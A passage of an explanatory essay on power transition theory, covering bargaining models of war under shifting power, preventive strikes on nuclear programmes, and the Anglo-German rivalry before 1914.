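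Jonathan Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017) estimates states' status from the diplomatic missions they sent each other, and finds that states with less status than their power would suggest were more likely to start conflicts. This gap between status and power is close to Organski's idea of dissatisfaction. But diplomatic recognition also reflects existing hostility. The United States had no embassy in Beijing for decades after the communist victory of 1949 because it did not recognise the new government, so China's low score was partly a result of the conflict that a researcher might use it to explain.

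### Satisfaction with an order

In the theory, dissatisfaction is a government's judgement that the existing order gives it less than its power entitles it to. None of these measures records that judgement. The alliance scores measure how closely a state is aligned with the dominant power, but a state can be friendly with that power and still want different rules. In the 1960s, for example, France remained an American ally but criticised the dollar's privileged position and left NATO's military command.

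Comparing every state with the dominant power also means that the dominant power can never score as dissatisfied, because its alliance portfolio always matches itself perfectly. Barber (2017), in *The United States and the Status Quo*, questioned whether a hegemon's satisfaction is innate. Donald Trump had won the presidency by promising to make America great again, which implied that existing arrangements were serving the country badly. A dominant power that wants to overturn its own order would still score as perfectly satisfied on S, tau-b and kappa.

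An international order also has several parts, and a state may like some of them and dislike others. *Power transition theory*, a 2022 thesis from the University of the Witwatersrand, proposes separating political from economic dissatisfaction. China, for example, has a veto in the UN Security Council and has grown rich through world trade, but it claims Taiwan and objects to American alliances in Asia. A single score would average these together, even though China could be content with most of the order and still go to war over Taiwan.

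A better measure would record the specific changes each government demanded, how much it valued them and whether other states refused them, using documents written before any war. Researchers would still disagree about which demands were sincere and which were bargaining positions. But they could distinguish a state that wants a particular province from one that wants to replace the dominant power's rules, which they cannot do from alliance portfolios.

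## How the speed of a power shift affects the risk of war

Even a dissatisfied state with a strong army should prefer to get what it wants without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why governments so often fail to do so. Both sides lose something by fighting, so they would do better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement the war would produce. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 15 in the fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 45 to the first state and 25 to the second, so both would prefer any division that gives the first state between 45 and 75.

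Fearon thought that many explanations of war, including Waltz's appeal to anarchy, do not explain why governments fail to reach a bargain that would avoid war. The lack of a world police force allows states to fight, but it does not stop them from negotiating. The usual account of preventive war also leaves this failure unexplained, because a rising state that fears an attack while it is still weak has a strong reason to offer its rival concessions.

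One of Fearon's main explanations for war is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and have reasons to bluff. Moul's explanation of why parity is dangerous also depends on uncertainty about who would win. Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem. A rising state cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength. It may sincerely offer generous terms for the next thirty years, but in ten years it will be able to demand better ones, and no court will hold it to the old ones. Two governments can therefore go to war even if they agree exactly on who would win now and who would win later.

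In this account, a declining state may go to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect to be attacked. Fearon's example is the 1991 Gulf War. The United States had no reason to expect Iraq to invade its territory, but Iraqi control of much of the Gulf's oil would have given Saddam Hussein great bargaining power over a country that depended on that oil, whatever his intentions.

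Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argued that bluffing is a poor explanation for some wars. The British government was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s, but became much surer after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. If uncertainty had been the main obstacle to a settlement, reaching one should then have become easier. Instead, the British concluded that they would rather fight than meet Hitler's demands.

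### The arithmetic of a sudden shift

Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining fail even when both sides have all the relevant information. Suppose a declining state and a rising one dispute a prize that yields 1 per period. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 today, so the prize is worth 10 today. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war now, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 2. War is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to it.

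To prevent a war, the rising state can hand over the entire prize, worth 1, this period. It can't credibly promise much for later, because once it is stronger it will concede only enough to keep the declining state from fighting. The best peaceful offer is therefore worth 1 plus the discounted value of what the declining state could get by fighting next period.

| Decliner's chance of winning next period | Value of war next period | Best peaceful offer now | Value of war now | Result |
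|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 4.5 | 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05 | 5 | Peace |
| 30% | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | 5 | War |

The break-even point in this example is about 64%, so a drop of more than six percentage points in one period leads to war. If the declining state's chance instead falls by five points in each of eight periods, it also ends up at 30%, but there is no war because the rising state can hand over enough of the prize in each period to make up for that period's loss of power.

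The result depends on who sets the terms after the shift. In Fearon's model, which the example follows, the rising state makes all the demands. Powell asked instead what the most generous rising state could credibly promise, which is everything except what it could secure for itself by fighting. Bargaining is then certain to fail if

δR₂ − R₁ > B − (R₁ + D₁)

where δ is the discount factor, B is the value of the whole prize, R₁ and R₂ are what the rising state could get by fighting now and next period, and D₁ is what the declining state could get by fighting now. The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is what the two states save by avoiding war.

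If the rising state would also lose 2 by fighting, R₁ is 1, D₁ is 5 and the saving is 4. When the decliner's chance of winning drops to 30%, R₂ is 5 and the left side is 3.5, so a peaceful bargain exists if the rising state is willing to be generous later. When the chance drops to 20%, R₂ is 6, the left side is 4.4, and no credible promise is large enough. If the chance falls to between about 24% and 64%, war depends on how hard the rising state will bargain once it is ahead. A reputation for moderation could therefore prevent war even during quite a large shift, which is close to Organski's view that a satisfied rising state is less dangerous.

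The example also assumes that both states foresee the shift, that they can prevent it only by war, and that war settles the matter permanently. The last assumption is often false, as the recoveries of West Germany and Japan after 1945 showed. If victory secured the prize for only five periods, and the declining state then had to accept the weak settlement it would have faced anyway, war would be worth about 1.3. That is less than the peaceful offer of 1.9, so even the sudden drop to 30% would not lead to war.

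The model also rules out any transfer of power itself. Fearon pointed out that a rising state may want to give away some of the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. He suggested that "compensation" in classical European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too, may have served this purpose. Finally, the model holds motives fixed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on a possible American lead in AI, points out that a state's intentions may change as its leaders change or as dominance comes within reach.

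Powell found the same mechanism in other situations. Where attacking first brings a large advantage, a state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to attack first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Territorial concessions can have a similar effect. If each one makes the receiving state only slightly stronger, the two sides can keep bargaining, even though one of them steadily loses ground. But if the next strip of land contains a mountain pass that would greatly improve the other side's chances in a war, the state that holds it may fight rather than give it up.

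However, a state may go to war to remove a threat even when power is not shifting. Powell also noted that deterrence costs money. If a state must spend 0.3 per period on its army for as long as a hostile rival exists, the total cost at a discount factor of 0.9 is 3. A war that cost less and was sure to eliminate the threat could look attractive.

### Slow shifts

Powell's condition compares one period with the next, but a declining state may look much further ahead. In 2017 the political scientist Colin Krainin proved that slow shifts can also cause war if they last long enough.

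Suppose the prize still yields 1 per period, but the discount factor is 0.99, so the stream is worth 100. War would reduce each side's payoff by 20. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning now, so war is worth 50 to it. That chance falls by five percentage points in each of the next ten periods. No single step comes close to meeting Powell's condition. In the first, for example, the rising state's payoff from war increases only from 10 to 15, while peace preserves a combined 40 for the two states.

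After ten periods, however, the rising state has an 80% chance of winning and can secure 60 by fighting, which is worth about 54 today. Even if it gave the declining state the entire prize until then, it could promise at most about 46. The declining state can get 50 from a war, so it attacks at the start.

In the earlier example, gradual decline was harmless because governments discounted the future heavily, so one period's income was a tenth of the prize's total value. Here it is a hundredth, so handing it over compensates the declining state for very little of its loss. Whether a shift counts as fast or slow therefore depends on how much the rising state can concede in the meantime and how far ahead the declining state looks. Krainin's result helps Copeland's argument, in which declining powers often fear a rival's growth over decades. It also makes the theory harder to test, because a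 researcher who finds a war after a slow shift can explain it by saying that leaders were patient.

### Whether faster growth brings more wars

Kim and Morrow gave less weight to speed. Their model follows two states through a transition that runs from time −1 to time 1, with equal power at time 0. *War and Power*, a university lecture that works through the model, shows how the declining state decides when to stop resisting. If it fights, the war fixes a settlement at today's odds for the rest of the transition. If it gives in, it avoids the cost of war but has to make larger and larger concessions as its power falls. For a state with a neutral attitude to risk, the moment at which it stops resisting is

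t = 1 − √(12C / g)

where C is the cost of war and g is how fast the rising state gains on it. With a cost of 0.03 and fast growth of 0.9, the declining state resists until t = 0.37, well after the two are equal. With slow growth of 0.3, it gives in at about t = −0.10, shortly before they are equal.

Like Powell, Kim and Morrow found that a faster decline makes the declining state more willing to fight. But war in their model also requires the rising state to issue a challenge before its opponent is ready to give in. Over the typical values they tried, the rising state was less willing to do so when it was growing quickly, presumably because it would soon be in a much better position. In data on the great powers, they did not find that faster shifts brought more war.

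In their model, dissatisfaction, low costs of war and a rising state's willingness to take risks all make war more likely. They also saw nothing special about parity, since a predictable shift should have the same effect on a rising state's demands whether it brings that state to 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's strength. This directly challenges Organski. Fearon's and Powell's models support the same conclusion, because in them a weak state that is about to become somewhat less weak can also create a commitment problem.

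The model's conclusions about the declining state's attitude to risk are less secure. Kim and Morrow concluded that a risk-averse declining state usually resists for longer. *War and Power* replaces their formula for how that state values each outcome with another and gets the opposite result over a wide range of attitudes to risk. It finds no decisive reason to prefer either formula.

Contrary to Kim and Morrow, Fogg found that faster shifts in CINC scores went with a higher probability of war, using more than 571,000 observations of pairs of states. This gives Powell some support, but CINC includes troops and military spending, so a government that expects a war and arms for it will appear to be rising quickly. In such cases, the expectation of war may be causing the fast shift.

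Fogg also recognised that a slow transition gives two states more opportunities to fight because it keeps them near parity for longer. Suppose a fast transition lasts five years with a 4% risk of war each year, and a slow one lasts twenty years with a 1.5% risk each year. The total risk is about 18% for the fast transition and 26% for the slow one. Researchers using yearly observations could correctly find that fast shifts are more dangerous in any given year, even though a government would be safer overall with the fast transition.

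### Shifts that a rival cannot see

Fearon and Powell treated the shift in power as something that simply happens, as when one population grows faster than another. But many of the fastest shifts follow a government's decision to build new weapons, and a rival can threaten to attack if the government goes ahead. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that such a threat should usually prevent both the buildup and a war, as long as the rival can see whether the government is building the weapons.

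Suppose a hostile neighbour's nuclear weapons would do a state 10 units of harm, and a preventive attack would do it 4. If the state is certain to detect a weapons programme, the neighbour does not start one, because the state would attack, and there is no war. If an attack would instead do the state 12 units of harm, it would not attack, so the neighbour can build the weapons openly and there is again no war.

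The danger comes when an attack is worthwhile but the programme is hard to detect. The neighbour may then try to build the weapons in secret, and the other state must act on suspicion. If that state would lose 4 by attacking and 10 by letting the neighbour get the weapons, it should attack whenever it thinks the chance that a programme exists is above 40%, so it will sometimes attack a country that has none.

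Debs and Monteiro applied this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in the 1990s but could not convince the Bush administration that it had. Powell's model gives no reason for war in this case, because no shift in power was coming, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's model the belief that one might be coming is enough. But the invasion is a difficult case for any theory that assumes rational leaders, since the administration kept its suspicions while inspectors were finding nothing, and the war cost far more than its planners expected.

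Under this theory, governments have a good reason to accept inspections, which make it harder to run a secret programme. But inspections help only if the rival trusts them. Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor at Osirak in 1981 even though it was under international safeguards.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons bring about the fastest large shifts in power in peacetime, so they are a good test of these theories. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counted more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Many of these attacks reflected governments' fear of the weapons but took place during wars that had started for other reasons. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors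 in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991.

Attacks have been much rarer outside ongoing wars. Israel bombed Osirak in 1981 and a Syrian reactor at al Kibar in 2007, and the United States struck Iraqi sites in 1993 and 1998. Other governments came close. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, and Egypt planned in 1967 to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye*, which covers 1942 to 2023, found that such attacks have become more common.

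The table compares some of the best-known decisions, including the attack on Iran in 2025.

| Programme | Possible attacker | Decision | What an attack was likely to involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | United States | No attack | A major war, with the Soviet army close to Western Europe |
| China, 1963–64 | United States | Considered, then rejected | War with a very large country |
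| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Attack | One raid on one reactor, while Iraq was fighting Iran |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | Considered, then a deal | A war in Korea, with Seoul in range of artillery |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Attack | One raid on one reactor |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States | Attack | Raids on several sites and Iranian missile strikes in return |

President Truman's refusal to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb is the hardest case for a simple theory of sudden shifts to explain. The United States had only about fifty atomic bombs in 1948, and a war might have brought Soviet troops to the English Channel. In the earlier example, if the declining state's losses from war were 7 instead of 2, fighting now would be worth nothing to it, and even the sudden drop to 30% would not tempt it to attack. American leaders also expected the shift to come later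 than it did. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August.

China's nuclear programme worried President Kennedy so much that, according to Fuhrmann, the US options against it included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. The United States held back partly because of the likely military consequences, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The threat to the United States was also less sudden than it first appeared, because China had no missile that could reach most American cities until about 1980. A first nuclear test can shift the balance with a distant superpower much more gradually than with a neighbour, where the change can be immediate.

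These explanations are plausible, but it is easy to decide afterwards that the losses from a war would have been too great. A proper test needs the estimates of those losses that leaders made at the time. It must also account for the many governments that never thought of attacking. Bélanger (2018) noted that the United States has seldom used preventive attacks against nuclear programmes, even though nuclear weapons shift the balance of power so much. The United States did not consider bombing Britain's programme in the early 1950s. A sudden shift creates a commitment problem only if the two states have something serious to fight about, so a theory of speed still needs an account of dissatisfaction or rivalry.

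The statistical evidence points to rivalry as well. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied attacks and serious plans for attacks between 1941 and 2000. They found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, if it posed a severe threat, for instance because the two countries had fought before. Their estimate for past violent conflict was 2.845, nearly three times its standard error. Other researchers obtained the same figure from the same data in 2020, which rules out a calculation error but does not test the finding on new data. Fuhrmann adds that every state attacked before it had nuclear weapons was undemocratic, although several democracies also pursued them.

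Fuhrmann and Kreps did not find that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred states. This seems to conflict with the American decisions on China and North Korea, and with India's decision not to attack Kahuta, which officials partly explained by fear of condemnation. One possible reason is that the study covers plans as well as attacks. A government may plan an attack because it feels threatened, then drop the plan for fear of retaliation or condemnation. Such a case would look like evidence that these fears do not deter states.

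The danger to the attacker also helps explain the timing of the attacks on Iran. Iran's enrichment programme had been public knowledge since 2002 and had advanced, with interruptions, for more than twenty years. By June 2025 Iran had over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. By then an attack had also become much less dangerous for Israel, which in 2024 had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally on Israel's border, and destroyed many of Iran's air defences. Israel attacked on 13 June, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. If the speed of the power shift alone had mattered, the quick growth of Iran's stockpile after 2021 should have brought an attack sooner.

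An attack can also make the next shift harder to detect. After the raid on Osirak, Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons programme, and in 1991 American planners did not know about some of its sites. Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors in July 2025, leaving them unable to verify what had happened to its enriched uranium. When the United States and Israel began another war against Iran in February 2026, they had less reliable information about its nuclear programme than before the first war.

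## The Anglo-German rivalry before 1914

Germany caught up with Britain over several decades, a much slower shift in power than a nuclear programme produces. The two countries went to war in August 1914, and their rivalry is the clearest modern case of a rising state overtaking a leading one shortly before a world war. Lee calls the First World War the "main battleground" for theories of power shifts. The case matters most to power transition theorists because they have so few other wars between a dominant power and its challenger to draw on.

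The case is also puzzling. As The National Interest's *China and America* notes, the historian Zara Steiner found few tangible conflicts of interest between Britain and Germany. Neither claimed the other's territory, they traded heavily, and their monarchs were first cousins. France and Russia had been Britain's main colonial rivals for much of the nineteenth century, yet Britain fought on their side in 1914.

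### Who overtook whom

Kugler and Organski calculated each great power's share of the great powers' combined output.

| Year | Britain | Germany | Germany as a percentage of Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 19.3% | 16.8% | 87% |
| 1900 | 17.8% | 16.4% | 92% |
| 1913 | 14.3% | 17.0% | 119% |

In 1913 the United States had 36.0% and Russia 16.9%.

Power transition theorists emphasize that Germany's output passed Britain's between 1900 and 1913, just before the war. But Germany's share of output hardly changed in 43 years. Germany moved ahead because Britain's share fell by five percentage points. By 1913 the United States produced two and a half times as much as Britain, so ranking states by output alone would make it the dominant power. A power transition theorist can answer that the United States was not yet competing for leadership among the great powers, but that is a political judgement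 that output figures cannot settle.

Copeland would compare Germany with Russia, which had nearly the same output and more than twice as many people. A balance-of-power theorist could use the same few numbers as the other two theorists to argue that Europe had three powers of similar size, none of them able to dominate the others alone.

Other measures give different dates for the approach to parity. The next table shows Germany's power as a percentage of Britain's. The CINC and naval figures come from Mandle (2025), in *Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited*, and the later GDP estimates are by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

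| Measure | Start | 1900 | Eve of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kugler and Organski's output | 87% (1870) | 92% | 119% (1913) |
| Maddison's GDP | 72% (1870) | 88% | 106% (1913) |
| CINC | 53% (1885) | 74% | 114% (1914) |
| Naval tonnage | 19% (1885) | – | 43% (1914) |

Germany had overtaken Britain by 1914 on every measure except naval tonnage. It did so on CINC in 1904–05. Both countries' CINC scores for 1914 include the first months of wartime mobilisation. If parity starts at 80%, the two countries were at parity for the whole period from 1870 on Kugler and Organski's figures, including more than forty years of peace. On CINC, parity began only after 1900. Germany never came close to matching Britain at sea, where Britain's leadership mattered most.

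None of these figures includes the British Empire. By Maddison's estimates, India's output in 1913 was about nine-tenths of Britain's. Britain could not use Indian resources as freely as its own, but more than a million Indians served in the war. Leaving India out therefore overstates Germany's lead.

Maddison's estimates also complicate Copeland's account. They put the output of the territory that became the Soviet Union at 116% of Germany's in 1870, 95% in 1900 and 98% in 1913, so Russia gained only slightly on Germany between 1900 and the war. But German leaders feared what Russia would become, and past output can't show whether that fear was justified.

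### Trade, colonies and battleships

By 1913 Germany made twice as much steel as Britain and slightly more of the world's manufactures. British manufacturers complained about German competition from the 1880s, but bankers, shippers and exporters profited from German growth. Germany began acquiring colonies in Africa and the Pacific in 1884. Most were poor, and Britain usually let Germany have them.

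Relations worsened in January 1896, when Kaiser Wilhelm II congratulated the president of the Transvaal, a Boer republic in southern Africa, on defeating a raid by a British force. The episode reminded the Germans that the Royal Navy could easily destroy their overseas trade. By that year, according to Mandle, German naval commanders were planning for a future war with Britain.

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office, persuaded parliament to pass navy laws in 1898 and 1900. He wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. Seligmann (2016) explains in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* that if Germany had 60 battleships, Britain would need at least 90 to be sure of winning. Tirpitz thought Britain could neither pay for that many nor find the crews, and would then have to accept Germany as an equal world power. His plan is the best evidence that Germany was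 a dissatisfied challenger in Organski's sense, because he designed the fleet to force the leading state to revise Germany's place in the world.

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and better armed than earlier ones that it made them obsolete. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this also erased Britain's existing lead. Germany planned three large ships a year under its 1906 navy law and four under its 1908 law. In 1909 many people in Britain suspected that Germany was secretly building even faster, and the government agreed to order eight ships in one year.

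1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race* counts 45 British dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction when the war began, against 26 German ones. Germany's total was 58% of Britain's, short of Tirpitz's two-thirds target. The British government had raised taxes on the rich to pay for the ships, while Germany's political system made new taxes very hard to pass. Organski counted political capacity as part of power, and in that respect Britain was still ahead of Germany, even though Germany had the larger economy.

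Historians disagree about how much the German fleet worried the Royal Navy. Some argue that British admirals feared French and Russian cruisers more and used the German threat to get money from the Treasury. Seligmann rejects this view because Japan had destroyed most of Russia's fleet by 1905, British naval intelligence had been warning about Germany since the start of the century, and Britain spent most of its money on battleships suited to fighting Germany in the North Sea. 1914-1918-online takes a middle position, that France and Russia drove British naval planning until well after 1906 but Germany had become the main concern by 1908.

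Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. If the German navy was not yet Britain's main worry, these agreements, or ententes, began largely as a way to protect an overstretched empire. They became more clearly anti-German after Germany challenged French influence in Morocco in 1905 and again in 1911, and Britain supported France both times.

In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to discuss limits on shipbuilding. Britain wanted to keep its naval lead more cheaply, while Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, which could have left France to face Germany without British help. Several German chancellors had wanted a naval agreement, but Tirpitz could block one, and the talks failed as Germany prepared another navy law.

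Tension then eased. Germany had effectively lost the naval race and was putting more money into its army. The two governments worked together to contain the Balkan wars of 1912–13, and by the summer of 1914 they had drafted agreements on a railway to Baghdad and on the possible division of Portugal's African colonies. British warships were visiting the German port of Kiel when a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June 1914. Power transition theory does not easily explain why Anglo-German relations improved in the years after Germany overtook Britain, when Germany had the strength to press its demands.

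### Why the war began in the Balkans

Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia for the assassination, and Germany promised on 5–6 July to support whatever Austria did. Austria declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia, which supported Serbia, ordered general mobilisation two days later. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and then invaded Belgium to advance on Paris. Britain entered the war on 4 August, the last of the five European great powers to do so.

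On 29 July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, offered to take no territory from France in Europe if Britain stayed neutral. This would be an odd move if Germany was fighting to replace Britain at the top of the international order. There is little evidence that German leaders in July 1914 planned to defeat Britain's friends first and face Britain later with the resources of a continent, though such a plan would have been coherent. The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks that by then Russia had replaced Britain as Germany's main enemy and that German policy had become more defensive.

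Henripin (2007), in *Taking Strategic Interactions Seriously*, nevertheless concludes that the war was fundamentally a German challenge to the British-led order. In the model, the dominant power and the challenger are each unsure how far the other will go to defend or overturn the existing order, and they learn from each other's behaviour as power shifts. This helps explain why crises over places like Morocco seemed so important. But the model explains Britain's distrust of Germany better than it explains Austria's attack on Serbia.

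A more modest version of power transition theory fits the case better. 1914-1918-online argues that the naval race did not cause the decision for war, but that losing it made German leaders panic about their country's place in the world, which made them more willing to take risks in July 1914. The race also influenced Britain's decision to fight. On this account, the Anglo-German rivalry made a European war more likely and helped turn it into a world war, but did not start it.

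The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *A Rising Power & the Coming of a Great War* (2014) gives less weight to shifts in power and blames bad decisions by the leaders of the time. This view is hard to dispute, since any of several governments could have stopped the crisis, but it does not explain why so many leaders thought fighting in 1914 was better than waiting.

### Germany's fear of Russia

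Copeland answers that German leaders expected Russia to threaten Germany's survival once it had finished industrialising and building up its military. Keck (2014) finds this answer convincing.

Admiral Georg von Müller's diary describes a meeting between the Kaiser and his military chiefs on 8 December 1912. Haldane had just warned the German ambassador that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it, because Britain could not tolerate a disturbance of the European balance of power. In *The “War Council” (December 1912)*, Müller reports that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said he considered war inevitable, "the sooner, the better". Tirpitz wanted to wait a year and a half. Moltke replied that the navy would still not be ready by then, while the army's position would get worse because Germany's opponents were arming faster.

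Nearly all historians have abandoned Fritz Fischer's 1969 argument that this meeting, held eighteen months before June 1914, produced a decision for war. Fischer himself denied in 1988 that he had made it. Müller wrote that the meeting had "almost no results", and complained that Moltke had not followed up with a proposal for an ultimatum to Russia or France. According to lecture notes at MIT OpenCourseWare, John Röhl held instead that Germany decided on war in November 1912, and that the council met to consider postponing it because of the British warning.

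Copeland's case does not require a fixed plan. Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debate the rest of his evidence in *New Light on 1914*. In February 1913 Bethmann and Moltke both wrote to Vienna to discourage an attack on Serbia. Bethmann said it would be a grave mistake to use force when there was a prospect of settling the conflict in more favourable conditions. Copeland takes this to mean that Germany was not yet ready for a general war, but Bethmann could equally have been hoping for a better diplomatic settlement.

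In July 1914 Germany encouraged Austria instead of holding it back. Bethmann's secretary, Kurt Riezler, recorded on 6 July that the chancellor thought an attack on Serbia could lead to a world war, and that "the future belongs to Russia". Two days later Bethmann told Riezler that Germany could expect to win if war came from the east, with Germany fighting for Austria rather than Austria for Germany. If war did not come, he said, Germany still had a chance of splitting Russia from France. Copeland infers from the word "still" that Bethmann preferred a general war and regarded a local war against Serbia as second best.

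Copeland and Trachtenberg disagree mainly about how German leaders ranked the possible outcomes. The right-hand column gives Copeland's summary of Trachtenberg's view.

| Germany's preference | Copeland | Trachtenberg |
|---|---|---|
| First | Continental war with Austria's support | Local war against Serbia |
| Second | Local war against Serbia | Negotiated peace |
| Third | Negotiated peace | Things as they were |
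| Fourth | Things as they were | Continental war with Austria's support |
| Fifth | Continental war without Austria | Continental war without Austria |

In Trachtenberg's version, Germany took a risk to help its ally and would have been relieved if Russia had backed down. Copeland's best evidence against this comes from the last two days of peace. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August although it did not plan to begin fighting there for several weeks, which made a late agreement between Russia and Austria much harder. A German official reportedly said that the government's only fear was that Russia would give in at the last moment. When a false report arrived that Britain would keep France neutral, Moltke complained that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well.

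This evidence is strong for Moltke, who had wanted war since at least 1912. It is weaker for Bethmann, who urged Austria on the night of 29–30 July to accept negotiations. Copeland regards that as an attempt to put the blame on Russia. Riezler's diary is also an imperfect source, because its July 1914 entries survive on loose sheets and some historians suspect he rewrote them after the war.

Thomas Otte and Hew Strachan deny that Bethmann was thinking about preventive war at all. Otte believes Bethmann wanted to keep the Austro-Serbian conflict local. Trachtenberg considers the preventive motive undeniable, citing Bethmann's own later admission that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". But he argues that Germany was not alone. A senior French general, Édouard de Castelnau, wrote on 30 July that France would never have a better opportunity, and on 6 August President Poincaré thought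 the worst thing that could happen was for Germany to accept American mediation. Copeland replies that the French believed war was coming anyway and wanted to fight it with Russia beside them, whereas Germany could have chosen peace. That distinction is persuasive for July 1914, but less so for French officers who had welcomed the idea of an early war in 1912 and 1913.

Stephen Schuker accepts that Germany was mainly responsible for the war but doubts that Russia gave it a good reason. German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army. Robert Jervis thinks the fear of Russia was not unreasonable, and Copeland's theory does not require proof of hostile plans. Keir Lieber's *The New History of World War I and What It Means* argues that German leaders had a less defensive motive and knowingly provoked the war to dominate the continent.

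Two other facts are harder to fit into Copeland's theory. He expects a declining state in a multipolar system to attack only when it has marked military superiority. In May 1914 Moltke told his Austrian counterpart that Germany was not superior even to the French, and he had long expected a war with France to be slow and exhausting. Germany was spending only about 3.5% of its national income on defence. Niall Ferguson argues that it could have afforded more but that its political institutions constrained spending. If so, part of its military decline was reversible, and under Copeland's own theory Germany should have armed and taken a hard line rather than started a war.

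Lee's emphasis on military plans explains why a quarrel in the east became an invasion in the west. Germany's war plan, associated with the former chief of staff Alfred von Schlieffen, was to defeat France quickly by going through Belgium and then turn on Russia, which was expected to mobilise slowly. New Russian railways threatened to ruin that timetable. The invasion of Belgium also made it much easier for the British government to take a divided cabinet and public into the war. The difficulty with this explanation is that some of the general staff's own studies had concluded that Germany could not surround and destroy the French army as planned.

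Most historians have moved away from blaming a single government. Annika Mombauer's *Guilt or Responsibility* (2015) describes a shift towards treating the crisis as an international event, with more attention to Serbia, Russia and France. Even so, fear of Russia appears so often in German documents that any theory focused on Britain leaves out much of what happened in Berlin.

### What the alliances did

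Before 1914 Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed one bloc, and France, Russia and, more loosely, Britain formed the other. This supports the claim that balances tend to form, because Germany's neighbours drew together as it grew stronger, and Britain put aside old quarrels to join them. In 1912 Haldane warned the German ambassador that Britain would not let Germany upset the balance of power by crushing France, which is close to the reasoning that balance-of-power theory attributes to states.

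The Anglo-German rivalry counts against the claim that a balance of power prevents great wars. A defender could say that the balance was uncertain because Britain had no treaty obliging it to fight for France. Many German leaders hoped until the last days that Britain would stay out, and a firm alliance might have deterred them. But the Kaiser had taken Haldane's warning seriously enough in 1912 to order preparations for a naval war with Britain, so British policy was not a complete mystery.

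Waltz blamed the war on the number of great powers. When several are roughly equal in strength, each depends so heavily on its allies that it cannot let one collapse, even a reckless one. Germany feared being left alone if Austria fell apart, and France feared the same about Russia. This explains the spread of a Balkan dispute better than Germany's overtaking of Britain does. It also means that balancing contributed to the danger, because the growing strength of France and Russia made German generals want to fight soon.

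### Why Britain did not fight the United States

The United States overtook Britain economically long before Germany did. Holmes (2014), in *The Anatomy of Peaceful Power Transitions*, observes that Germany, Japan and the United States were all rising at Britain's expense, but of the three, Britain fought only Germany in 1914. Researchers therefore use the American case as a control to see what was different about the German one.

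Britain and the United States did have quarrels. In 1895 the United States demanded that Britain accept arbitration over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. President Cleveland hinted at war, and Britain gave way. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to an equal say over any canal across Central America, and in 1903 the British judge on a tribunal infuriated Canada by siding with the Americans over the Alaskan border.

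According to Progress in Political Economy, power transition theorists attribute the peace between Britain and the United States to American satisfaction with the existing order. But in 1895 the United States wanted changes and threatened force to get them. It became satisfied partly because Britain conceded what it wanted, so its satisfaction was as much a result of the peaceful transition as a cause.

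Layne argued in 1994 that Britain gave way to the United States because it was strategically weak and had more dangerous rivals elsewhere. The Kaiser's message to the Transvaal arrived less than three weeks after Cleveland's threat, and Britain could not handle enemies on every side. If Layne is right, Germany's rise helped keep the peace between Britain and the United States, and the cases of Germany and the United States overtaking Britain are not independent.

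The rising states' demands also mattered. Britain could give up influence in Central America without endangering London, but Germany wanted a large fleet a few hundred miles from the British coast and British neutrality while it fought France. Conceding either could have left Britain much weaker in the next dispute, and concessions of that kind are dangerous in Fearon's and Powell's models. More tactful German diplomacy would not have removed that problem, although a smaller German navy might have.

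Britain and the United States shared a language and had elected governments, and many scholars think these also helped keep the peace. The American and German cases differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much each difference contributed. The comparison does show that a rising state can press demands on a leading one without causing a war.

### British and American decline compared

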